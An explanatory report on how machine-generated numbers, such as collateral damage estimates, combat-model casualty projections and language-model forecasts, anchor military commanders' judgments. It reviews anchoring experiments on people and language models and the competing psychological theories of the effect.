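# Anchoring of Commanders' Judgments on Machine-Generated Numerical Estimates

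## What anchoring is and which machine numbers reach commanders

Anchoring is the drift of people's estimates toward a number they have just seen. For example, suppose a staff is planning an assault on a defended city. Before the commander has formed any view of the likely casualties, a planning officer runs the plan through a casualty model, and the first slide of the briefing shows its estimate of 6,000. The commander thinks this is too pessimistic, allows for surprise and air support, and settles on 3,400. Without the slide, the same commander might have said 2,000, but nobody can know because nobody asked for an estimate before the briefing.

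The 6,000 is an anchor, a number that a person sees before making their own estimate. The anchoring effect is the shift of later estimates toward the anchor, compared with estimates made with no anchor or a different one. The 6,000 is also a point estimate, a single figure with no range around it. The software that produced it is a decision aid, which military documents call a decision-support system. The commander was not necessarily wrong to move toward the figure, since a competent model's output is evidence. Most of the experiments relevant to this case use civilian tasks, and many of the military ones involve no numerical estimate.

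### Which numbers, and who acts on them

The best publicly documented machine number is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians from one strike. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2015 instruction how analysts should produce it from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. A strike was graded "5-High" when its casualty estimate exceeded a cutoff in the rules of engagement. Every 5-High target counted as sensitive and went through a separate approval process. The Joint Chiefs warned analysts and commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

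In practice, the cutoff determined who decided on a strike. Defense Daily reported that a strike commander whose estimate exceeded it had to go up the chain to the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the defense secretary or even the president. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who had been a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said the cutoff was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. He also recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for 15, and said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best.

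The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. It kept the estimates, whose accuracy is disputed. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that nobody compares the anticipated deaths with the actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman said it is generally impractical to compile statistics on what a single tool contributes. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA disagreed strongly and pointed to differences between predicted and actual damage. If Garlasco is right, commanders have no track record to help them judge how much weight to give the estimates.

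Staffs use projections of a force's own losses, like the 6,000, to plan hospital beds, evacuation and replacements, and political leaders may weigh them in deciding whether to fight.

Probabilities of success bear on the choice between plans. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mostly American decision aids and listed tasks that officials and vendors had proposed for them, including forecasting combat outcomes and the chance that a course of action, the military term for a candidate plan, will succeed. Some items were already on the market and others were aspirations, so inclusion on the list is weak evidence of use. Software that drafts plans also exists in experimental form. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such system, COA-GPT.

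These probabilities deserve more suspicion than an estimated blast radius. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, which lack accurate models and direct observations. Probasco and colleagues add that few tactical or operational models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated, and that commanders receive their outputs anyway.

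The expected length of a fight determines how many troops, shells and spare parts it will need. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged in September 2026 that the department had underestimated the length of past wars. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that his office was working on the supply data needed to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days. At lower levels of command, forecasts cover less time. US Army artillery units report their ammunition stocks and what they expect to need over the next one to three days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and proposes software that would keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to review and send. Every quantity in such a draft would be an anchor, because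 the commander would see it before working out their own figure.

A single decision can involve several of these numbers in turn. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which analysts get a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and a collateral damage estimate. One target then prepares to move, the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, and the system produces a new estimate. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the second figure with the first still in mind.

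### What decision aids were doing in 2025 and 2026

The best-known decision aid of these years was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence feeds and helps staffs find and rank targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite 20,000 active users for 2025, and a Pentagon official quoted by Harper counted about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. This consolidation is relevant to anchoring because a staff with one system probably has fewer independent figures to compare with the first one it sees.

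Maven was used heavily in the war with Iran, which US and Israeli forces began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and Stanley spoke of 13,000 in 38 days. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, described how Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritize targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude supplying an additional reasoning layer within it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

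On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports drawing on US officials attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Even if the press reports are right, Minab should not be used as an example of anchoring, because they describe a mistake about what the building was and not a commander who stayed too close to a number.

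That caution applies to most of what the public knows about Maven. Its documented uses are finding targets, ranking them, and passing them to the units that fire. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders were using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. A probability of success or an expected end date would bear on that second question. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco present their ammunition tool as not yet built, though they allow that parts of it may be in development and that classification limits what outsiders can see. Staffs have used models of losses and force size for decades and presumably still do, but it is much harder to find a public account of a named AI system giving a named commander a casualty projection for a campaign. The exception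 is the collateral damage estimate, which targeting staffs routinely produced with dedicated software well before the present generation of AI.

### The wheel experiment

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants estimated various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

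The anchoring index puts the size of the effect on a common scale. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the difference between their anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

At an index of 0 the wheel would have made no difference. At 1 the estimates would have moved point for point with it.

A wheel spin is an uninformative anchor, meaning it carries no evidence about the quantity being estimated. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, give two reasons for preferring such anchors in research. First, if a number that people agree is irrelevant still shifts their answers, the shift is clearly a bias. Second, an obviously random number rules out the explanation that participants took it as a hint from the experimenter. Other researchers derived the anchor from participants' own phone numbers before asking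 them what year Attila the Hun was defeated.

The casualty model's estimate of 6,000 is an informative anchor, meaning that it carries some evidence, so a positive index would not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Chapman and Johnson point out that experiments with informative anchors often vary the order of the information instead. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250, while another saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had the same information but gave too much weight to the early terms.

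An officer who checks a strike against a casualty cutoff of 15 is making the same higher-or-lower comparison that Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to make with a number from a wheel. It is an open question whether the cutoff then pulls the officer's own estimate of the likely toll toward 15.

### Measuring the pull of a machine's number

Studies of advice use a different measure. The person first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

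weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the commander in the opening case had written down an estimate of 2,000 before the briefing, then seen the model's 6,000 and settled on 3,400. The model's estimate was 4,000 higher than the commander's first one, and the commander moved up by 1,400, so the weight of advice is 1,400 / 4,000 = 0.35. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright.

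The formula requires the commander's own first estimate, here 2,000, and there is none when the machine's number comes first, as it did in the opening case. A final figure of 3,400 could come from a commander who would have said 2,000 without the machine and moved a third of the way toward its number, or from one who would have said 3,400 anyway and ignored the slide. Asking commanders afterwards what they would have said does not help much, because they have already seen the anchor when they answer.

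Comparing people who see different numbers avoids the problem, because nobody has to state an unaided view. Suppose a large group of officers receives the same plan, with half randomly assigned a briefing that projects 6,000 and the other half one that projects 3,000. If their median estimates are 3,400 and 2,350, the anchoring index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the projections, which is 1,050 / 3,000, or 0.35. Because the officers were assigned at random, the two halves would have given about the same answers without a number, so the gap between their medians comes from the projections. A third group that sees no projection would show how far each version moved people from their unaided estimates.

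The two measures agree in this example for a reason. If everyone's final estimate is a blend, with weight *w* on the machine's number *A* and 1 − *w* on the private estimate *x* that they would otherwise have given, then

final estimate = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wA*

The typical *x* is the same in both groups and cancels out, leaving *w* times the difference in anchors, so the index is exactly *w*. In practice, someone who has already committed to 2,000 on paper may give the model less weight than someone who starts from its output. A weight of advice from an experiment in which people answered first is therefore only a rough guide to what happens when they see the slide first.

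The comparison describes groups and needs at least two versions of the number. In a real operation, the staff shows one projection to one commander, so no index can be calculated for that decision, however suspicious the final estimate looks.

Anchoring is easy to confuse with automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following a machine's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong, whereas anchoring requires neither a machine nor contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves, or less than the same advice from a person would get. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who identified a target, saw advice and could then change their answer. The task involved no numerical estimate, so it yields no anchoring index.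 Aversion and anchoring can also occur in the same decision. A commander who privately estimated 2,000 casualties and raised that to 3,400 after seeing the casualty model's higher estimate moved toward the anchor, but if the model had an excellent record, the commander still gave its estimate too little weight.

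## How combat models and language models produce their estimates

The weight a commander should give a figure like the 6,000 depends partly on how the staff got it. The older methods are loss-rate tables, attrition equations, models fitted to past battles, and simulations run many times. Staffs can now also ask a language model. Each method turns somebody's assumptions into a number, and the staff can easily give the commander the number without stating the assumptions.

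### Loss-rate tables

A loss-rate table lists planning factors, which are standard figures that staffs multiply to get other estimates. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) reproduces the one that the US Army published in 1987. It gives the percentage of its strength that a unit should expect to lose each day in various kinds of operation. To estimate daily losses, a staff officer picks the row that fits the plan and multiplies the percentage by the unit's strength.

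Take a division of 15,000 soldiers attacking an enemy position. The battle-loss rate for the first day is 3.8 percent:

15,000 × 0.038 = 570

If the officer decides that the enemy is holding a fortified zone, the rate is 6.3 percent:

15,000 × 0.063 = 945

The division, the enemy and the ground are the same in both calculations, but the estimate rose by two-thirds because the officer chose a different row. A third row, for a meeting engagement (two moving forces running into each other), has a rate of 2.4 percent and would have produced an estimate of 360. The gap between the first two estimates also widens with time. The rates for later days are 1.9 percent against a position and 3.2 percent against a fortified zone. If the officer applies every rate to the original strength, the estimated losses over five days are 1,710 soldiers against a position and 2,865 against a fortified zone.

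A commander who sees only "570" cannot tell that it is a round number multiplied by a historical average, because it looks like a count. If the officer had written "350 to 950, depending on how well they have dug in", the commander could have asked how well they had dug in.

The table also has no entry for the enemy's numbers, weapons or training. According to Anderson, the Army derived the rates mainly from the First World War and the Korean War. Staff officers planning for war with Iraq in 1990 had several such tables, each with its own data and method. One listed the force ratios that planners should aim for but did not identify the battles they were based on. One US corps's plan also put most Iraqi units at 75 percent capability without explaining how that figure was calculated.

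### Lanchester equations

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a two-sided method during the First World War. In its best-known form, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still shooting:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*

d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

*B* and *R* are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting at time *t*. The coefficient *b* is the number of Red soldiers that one Blue soldier puts out of action per unit of time, and *r* is the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier puts out of action. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating removes time and leaves

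*b*(*B*₀² − *B*²) = *r*(*R*₀² − *R*²)

where *B*₀ and *R*₀ are the starting strengths. Analysts call this the square law. Doubling the size of a force helps it as much as making each soldier four times as effective.

These equations assume aimed fire, with every soldier able to find a target. Lanchester had another version for fire into an area, where losses also depend on how many targets the area contains:

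d*B*/d*t* = −*ρRB*

d*R*/d*t* = −*βBR*

Here *ρ* and *β* measure how effective Red's and Blue's area fire is. If they are equal, the two sides lose soldiers one for one.

Suppose 15,000 Blue soldiers fight 10,000 Red soldiers. Blue's losses under various assumptions are as follows.

| Assumptions | Blue losses |
|---|---|
| Aimed fire, equal effectiveness, Red fights to the last soldier | 3,820 |
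| Aimed fire, equal effectiveness, Red withdraws after losing 30 percent | 1,809 |
| Aimed fire, Red soldiers half as effective, Red fights to the last soldier | 1,771 |
| Aimed fire, Red soldiers twice as effective, Red fights to the last soldier | 10,000 |
| Area fire, equal effectiveness, Red fights to the last soldier | 10,000 |

The forces are identical in every row. Analysts can estimate *b* and *r* from weapons tests or past battles, but they cannot measure them for a battle that has not happened. Choosing between aimed and area fire matters as much as doubling Red's effectiveness, and the final estimate would not show which was chosen.

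### Models fitted to past battles

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, thought that models should start from what had happened in real battles. His method gives each side a combat power *P*:

*P* = *S* × *V* × *CEV*

*S* is the force's strength, scored from its troops and weapons. *V* adjusts for circumstances such as terrain, weather and whether the force is attacking or defending. *CEV*, the combat effectiveness value, measures how well one side fights compared with the other when strength and circumstances are equal. The ratio of the two sides' combat power indicates who should win, and further factors drawn from past battles give the expected losses and rate of advance.

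The version of the software that Dupuy's organisation used in 1990 drew on nine databases. The main one covered 752 division-level engagements from the twentieth century. Anderson describes the software as an attempt to quantify leadership, morale, training and experience, which Army doctrine left to the commander's judgment. For example, the share of a force that surrendered served as an indicator of its will to fight. The mathematician James Taylor helped combine the historical data with Lanchester's equations so that the model could project losses over time.

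Unlike the 1987 table, this method accounts for the enemy. Someone must still score an army's effectiveness before the fighting starts, and that score is largely a judgment when the opponent has fought no recent battles. Dupuy's forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War were much more accurate than the Army's own, though a single lopsided war is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

### Repeated simulation

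A Monte Carlo simulation runs the same battle hundreds or thousands of times. On each run, the program draws random values for whatever is uncertain, such as whether a missile hits, and records the losses. The result is a distribution of losses, which a staff may then reduce to its average.

That average can be a number that no single run produced. Suppose a planner puts a 60 percent chance on the enemy holding an ordinary position and a 40 percent chance on a fortified zone, and simulates only that uncertainty, using the 1987 rates. Each run returns a loss of either 570 or 945, and the average is 0.6 × 570 + 0.4 × 945 = 720. If the planner had ruled out fortifications, every run would have returned 570, but that agreement would not be evidence that 570 was right.

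General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, ran a computer model of the coming war hundreds of times between August 1990 and January 1991. One scenario ended with 10,000 Americans killed and 35,000 wounded, and another produced 30,000 casualties in the first twenty days. Anderson calls this a primitive Monte Carlo method, which seems to overstate what the runs could show. Rerunning a model under different scenarios shows what might happen in each, but the share of runs with a given result is its probability only if the scenarios come up as often as they would in reality.

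### The "base of sand"

Varying the inputs does not help if the model itself is wrong. Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal made this criticism in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), a RAND Corporation paper. They argued that the Pentagon was becoming more dependent on combat models, many of which lacked a solid foundation. In their view, it was putting effort into the surrounding technology, such as linking simulations together, while showing far too little interest in whether the substance of the models was valid.

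An analyst who applied the aimed-fire version of Lanchester's two laws to a battle fought mostly with area fire could run the model ten thousand times and never find the mistake. One model's output can also be another's input. Army planners used a division's rates of advance to estimate how long a whole campaign would take, so an error in those rates would have carried over into the campaign estimate. Anderson cites Manfred Braitinger, a German maker of war-forecasting software, who noticed that models built by separate contractors for the Army and the Air Force differed widely in how easily an aircraft could be shot down.

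A model that is wrong about casualties can still be useful for comparing plans if its error affects all of them about equally. If it overstates every plan's losses by half, for example, their ranking stays the same. But that does not make its casualty projection a reliable forecast. Probasco and colleagues were still reporting a lack of validation in 2024, so the criticism of these projections remains current.

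### Language models asked for an estimate

A language model produces a number the same way it produces any other text. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the process repeats. A reasoning model first generates working text, which becomes part of its input. If the staff has connected the language model to a combat model, it can run the combat model and report the result. Otherwise, it may produce the estimate without an explicit attrition equation, using only patterns from training and the contents of the prompt, including any number the planner typed.

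Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured what such a number does to the probabilities. The prompts mentioned a random number, 10 or 65, and asked for percentages such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability *p*ᵢ of each whole-number answer *i* from 0 to 100 percent, and then the expected answer:

expected answer = Σ *i* × *p*ᵢ

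The higher anchor usually raised the expected answer. Across six models, the median shift was 7.17 percentage points. This gives an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and the models, such as GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, were small and old.

Larger models of the period also showed anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with high and low hints, and only 11 of 162 differences ran against the direction of the hint. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found less anchoring in larger models and the least in reasoning models, though most models were still at or above the human range of 0.4 to 0.6.

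### The missile programme experiment

The test closest to military planning concerned procurement. *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School study, gave eight models the planning data for the Joint Common Missile, a real programme that the Pentagon approved and then cancelled. The data contained two conflicting sets of numbers. The programme office's draft baseline allowed 48 months for development and $108,000 to $120,000 per missile, while independent cost analysts in the Pentagon expected 72 to 144 months and $153,000.

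Each model answered the same survey 30 times, making 240 runs in total. Last compared the answers with those of 31 acquisition professionals from an earlier survey, and counted an answer as anchored if it kept to the programme office's numbers without adjusting toward the independent estimate. By that measure, 91.3 percent of the model runs and 41.9 percent of the professionals were anchored. Seven of the eight models, including the reasoning versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, chose the programme office's schedule and cost in every run. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the office's 48-month schedule in only 9 of its 30 runs. Last gives two different figures for the share of professionals who chose that schedule, 42 percent and 56.7 percent, both far below the models' share.

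This is good evidence that models repeat an optimistic official number, but weaker evidence of anchoring. Every model and every person saw the same baseline, so the study yields no anchoring index. There were also other reasons to favour the baseline, since it matched the approved funding and the date when the services needed the missile. Last suggests that the models favoured it because more items in the data supported it. The people had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in increments before they took the survey. Thirty runs of one model also provide much less information than responses from thirty people.

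The result may matter more to a staff than the explanation. The staff's own figure is likely to appear in several places in a planning file, and a dissenting figure once.

### Whether newer models resist

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in seven language models from four companies. Over 12,350 calls, the models read short management scenarios, each designed to trigger one of six biases, and answered on a fixed scale, with thinking limits ranging from zero to 8,192 tokens. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people. Telling a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring scenarios, but with so few scenarios, this could still be chance (*p* = .057).

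Kraishan's experiment was a weak test of very long reasoning because the models' reasoning stayed short even when the token limit was high. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest setting.

Asking a model for several estimates is another possible way to reduce anchoring, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested it on 50 factual questions. The prompts included a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5, and described it as either the output of a random-number generator or a figure from a reliable source. Models gave either one answer or five weighted answers, which Jhang averaged. The anchoring index here uses logarithms, so an index of 1 means that the answers differed by the same ratio as the anchors,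 about 2.25 to 1.

When given random anchors and asked for a single answer, the small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, and its answers after the high number were typically more than twice those after the low one. Asking for five estimates cut the index to 0.338 and the ratio to about 1.3. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, the same request raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197. These figures are descriptive and don't confirm an effect, but they are a reason to test the technique on a particular model before relying on it. The five estimates came from a single response, so each could influence the next.

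Two newer models in Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, barely changed their estimates when the number they were shown was random. Jhang's screening flagged that GPT-6.1 Sol may have known the answers already and so had no need to estimate them. Sonnet 5.5 passed that screening, so its result is better evidence of resistance to anchoring. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found a small effect in Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of text. Jev judged how long a shoplifter's sentence should be after reading an irrelevant dice total. A total of 9 instead of 3 added 0.30 months to the sentence, compared with 2.53 months in the human experiment that inspired the test.

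None of these experiments asked for casualty projections, so it is unclear how far this resistance extends to them. The casualties of a future battle are not a fact that anyone can recall. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models follow anchors when their confidence is low and resist them when it is high, whether or not their own answers are accurate. If that holds for military questions, a planner's number will influence a model most on uncertain questions, where the staff most wants a second opinion.

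### How a planner's guess comes back

Suppose a planner expects an assault to cost 600 casualties and mentions this working figure in the prompt. Without it, the model would have answered 1,200. If the model gives the planner's figure a weight of 0.4, it answers

0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 600 = 960

The commander now sees 600 from the staff and 960 from the model. Because the figures differ, they look independent. Averaging them gives 780, whereas averaging the planner's 600 with the model's unprompted 1,200 would have given 900. The planner's guess therefore has 70 percent of the weight in the average instead of the intended half. Giving a second model the same prompt would probably not fix this, and different models can share errors whatever the prompt.

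Designers of forecasting systems sometimes include an estimate in the prompt deliberately, because a good starting estimate is useful evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the current market price was the most powerful single input for questions that had a prediction market. Most models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) stayed close to the market's probabilities when the prompt included them. This is sensible if the market is well informed, but a reader who takes the model's forecast as confirmation of the market is counting the market twice.

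*LEAP* (2026), another forecasting method, guards against a similar kind of double counting. It bases the starting estimate on historical data when reliable data exist. Otherwise, it usually asks the model for a starting estimate before showing it any evidence. The model then assesses each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines the results. A staff could use part of this method by asking the model for a casualty estimate before giving it their own.

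## How a first number pulls later estimates toward it

Psychologists agree that anchoring happens but disagree about why. In the opening case, a slide showing 6,000 casualties may have raised the commander's estimate from 2,000 to 3,400, and at least five explanations could account for the increase. The explanations differ on when the pull should be strong, how long it should last, and whether it should persist after people learn that the number is worthless. In the experiments that test these explanations, researchers mostly asked civilians about things like rivers, prices and buildings.

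### Five explanations of the same 3,400

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. Later researchers proposed that people stop at the first plausible value. Suppose a commander would believe any figure from 1,000 to 3,400 casualties. If a slide shows 6,000, the commander adjusts down and stops at 3,400. If it shows 200, the commander adjusts up and stops at 1,000. If adjusting takes effort, hurry and distraction should strengthen anchoring, and a reward for accuracy should weaken it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people also stop early because they dislike giving extreme answers when they are uncertain.

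The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that anchoring works through memory. Under their selective accessibility model, described in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999), people check whether the anchor could be right by looking for evidence that it is. To judge whether the assault could cause 6,000 casualties, the commander thinks of minefields, street fighting and an earlier attack that went badly. When the commander then makes an estimate, these come to mind more easily than surprise and air support. The pull should therefore be strongest on estimates of the quantity that the anchor described, and rewards for accuracy should do little to reduce it if this recall is automatic.

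According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, the first number changes how large other numbers seem without changing the commander's beliefs about the battle. Someone who has just considered 15 pounds may feel that 1,000 pounds is too much for a giraffe. After a slide showing 6,000, a loss of 2,000 seems light, so a commander who expects moderate losses picks a bigger number to express the same expectation. This distortion should disappear once the commander considers a different number on the same scale.

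The commander may also infer that the staff showed the 6,000 figure because it was informative. If this were the only explanation, a number that people knew to be random would have no effect.

The last explanation concerns noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. A commander whose estimate could fall anywhere from 1,000 to 3,400 is easier to sway than one who is sure the number is within 100 of 2,000. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* tested this in 11 experiments whose plans were registered in advance, with 3,552 participants judging things like hotel prices and the number of dots in a picture. Larger quantities left more room for uncertainty and produced more anchoring. Comparisons of relevant and irrelevant anchors indicated that noise amplified the anchoring but did not create it, so one of the other explanations is still needed to account for the effect itself. If the pattern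 holds for casualties, a projection for a whole campaign should pull a commander's estimate more strongly than one for a platoon.

### Evidence on memory and scale

Chapman and Johnson describe several experiments that favour selective recall. In one, Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, then timed how quickly they recognised words. People asked about 5°C were faster with "cold" and "snow", and those asked about 20°C were faster with "hot" and "sun". In another, an anchor for the width of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its width strongly but estimates of its height only slightly, even though both were in metres.

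Later tests of the model have had mixed results. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a key experiment, and that attempt failed. But Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, supported one of the model's less obvious predictions, that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only what the question would have brought to mind anyway.

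A more serious problem for scale distortion is that anchors still affect estimates after people have considered other numbers on the same scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale before they estimated anything, and each estimate still moved toward its own anchor. The effect can also last for days. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) anchored people's beliefs about the economy and charitable giving, and still found the effect when they questioned 895 of them again in a survey that began five days after the first one closed. Participants may have remembered their estimates from the first survey, but a momentary distortion of the scale would not explain that either.

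An experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, which Chapman and Johnson also describe, is hard to explain by insufficient adjustment. One group estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest with no anchor. The experimenters then asked a second group whether the true height was higher or lower than the value that 15 percent of those estimates fell below. If the question had no influence, about 15 percent of the second group should have said "lower", but far more did. Similarly, merely asking officers "will it be more than 6,000?" would make more of them think it will, before any of them has started adjusting toward a figure of their own.

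### Whether people stop adjusting too soon

Insufficient adjustment does make one prediction that is easy to test. If people move away from an anchor in steps, giving them less time should leave them closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this down as a formula. If each step has size *s*, each pause between steps lasts *p* seconds, and the person takes at most *n* steps, then after *t* seconds

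adjustment = *s* × ⌊*t*/*p*⌋ while *t* < *np*, and *s* × *n* from then on

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A commander who starts at 6,000 and moves 650 casualties every two seconds, for at most four steps, reaches 4,700 after four seconds and stops at 3,400 after eight. An interruption at four seconds would therefore add 1,300 to the estimate.

Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or half the true length. Half of them had a limit of about two minutes for the whole task, which cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. Anchoring was very strong, with estimates averaging 1,567 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones. The gap was 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference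 that could easily be due to chance. In another study, 368 people answered standard questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood, with either seven seconds or unlimited time. The anchors again shifted estimates, and the time limit made no detectable difference.

The remaining two studies changed how people answered, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. When 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line that also showed the anchor, they overshot, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. When 60 people had to choose between two possible counts of a letter on a screen, the anchor had no significant effect. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* found anchoring even in people who could look directly at what they were estimating, but the line and letter results suggest that it goes too far in describing anchoring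 as a universal feature of any estimation task.

Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. This pooled figure is a little less informative because two of the studies found no ordinary anchoring that time pressure could strengthen. People in a hurry may also adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. But the two studies with normal anchoring had similar results, and the idea that people adjust steadily away from the anchor now looks doubtful. Röseler and colleagues think some adjustment model is still the most promising explanation, and suggest that people move back and forth as they adjust.

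### How large the effect is

The largest summary of the evidence is Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis in *Management Science*, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. It combines 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, with a small correction for sample size. Suppose one group of officers sees a low casualty projection and another sees a high one, and the estimates in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000. A *g* of 0.825 means the group averages differ by about 825 casualties. The average officer in the high group would give a higher estimate than about 80 percent of the low group. In a random pair with one officer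 from each group, the one who saw the high projection would give the higher estimate about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the projections had no influence. Psychologists consider this a large effect, although the officer who saw the low projection would still give the higher estimate in about 28 percent of pairs.

*g* is a different measure from the anchoring index. If the two projections were 3,000 casualties apart, a difference of 825 would give an index of about 0.28. If the officers agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 400, the same *g* would mean a difference of only 330 casualties and an index of 0.11. So a staff cannot use the meta-analysis to predict how many casualties a given slide will add to a commander's estimate.

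There are also reasons to be cautious about the average effect. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, though the effect remained large after they corrected for it. About 94 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the effects rather than sampling error. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average anchoring effect has no clear meaning because it depends on which studies researchers happened to run. For example, if questions about river lengths produce large effects, running more studies of them would raise the average.

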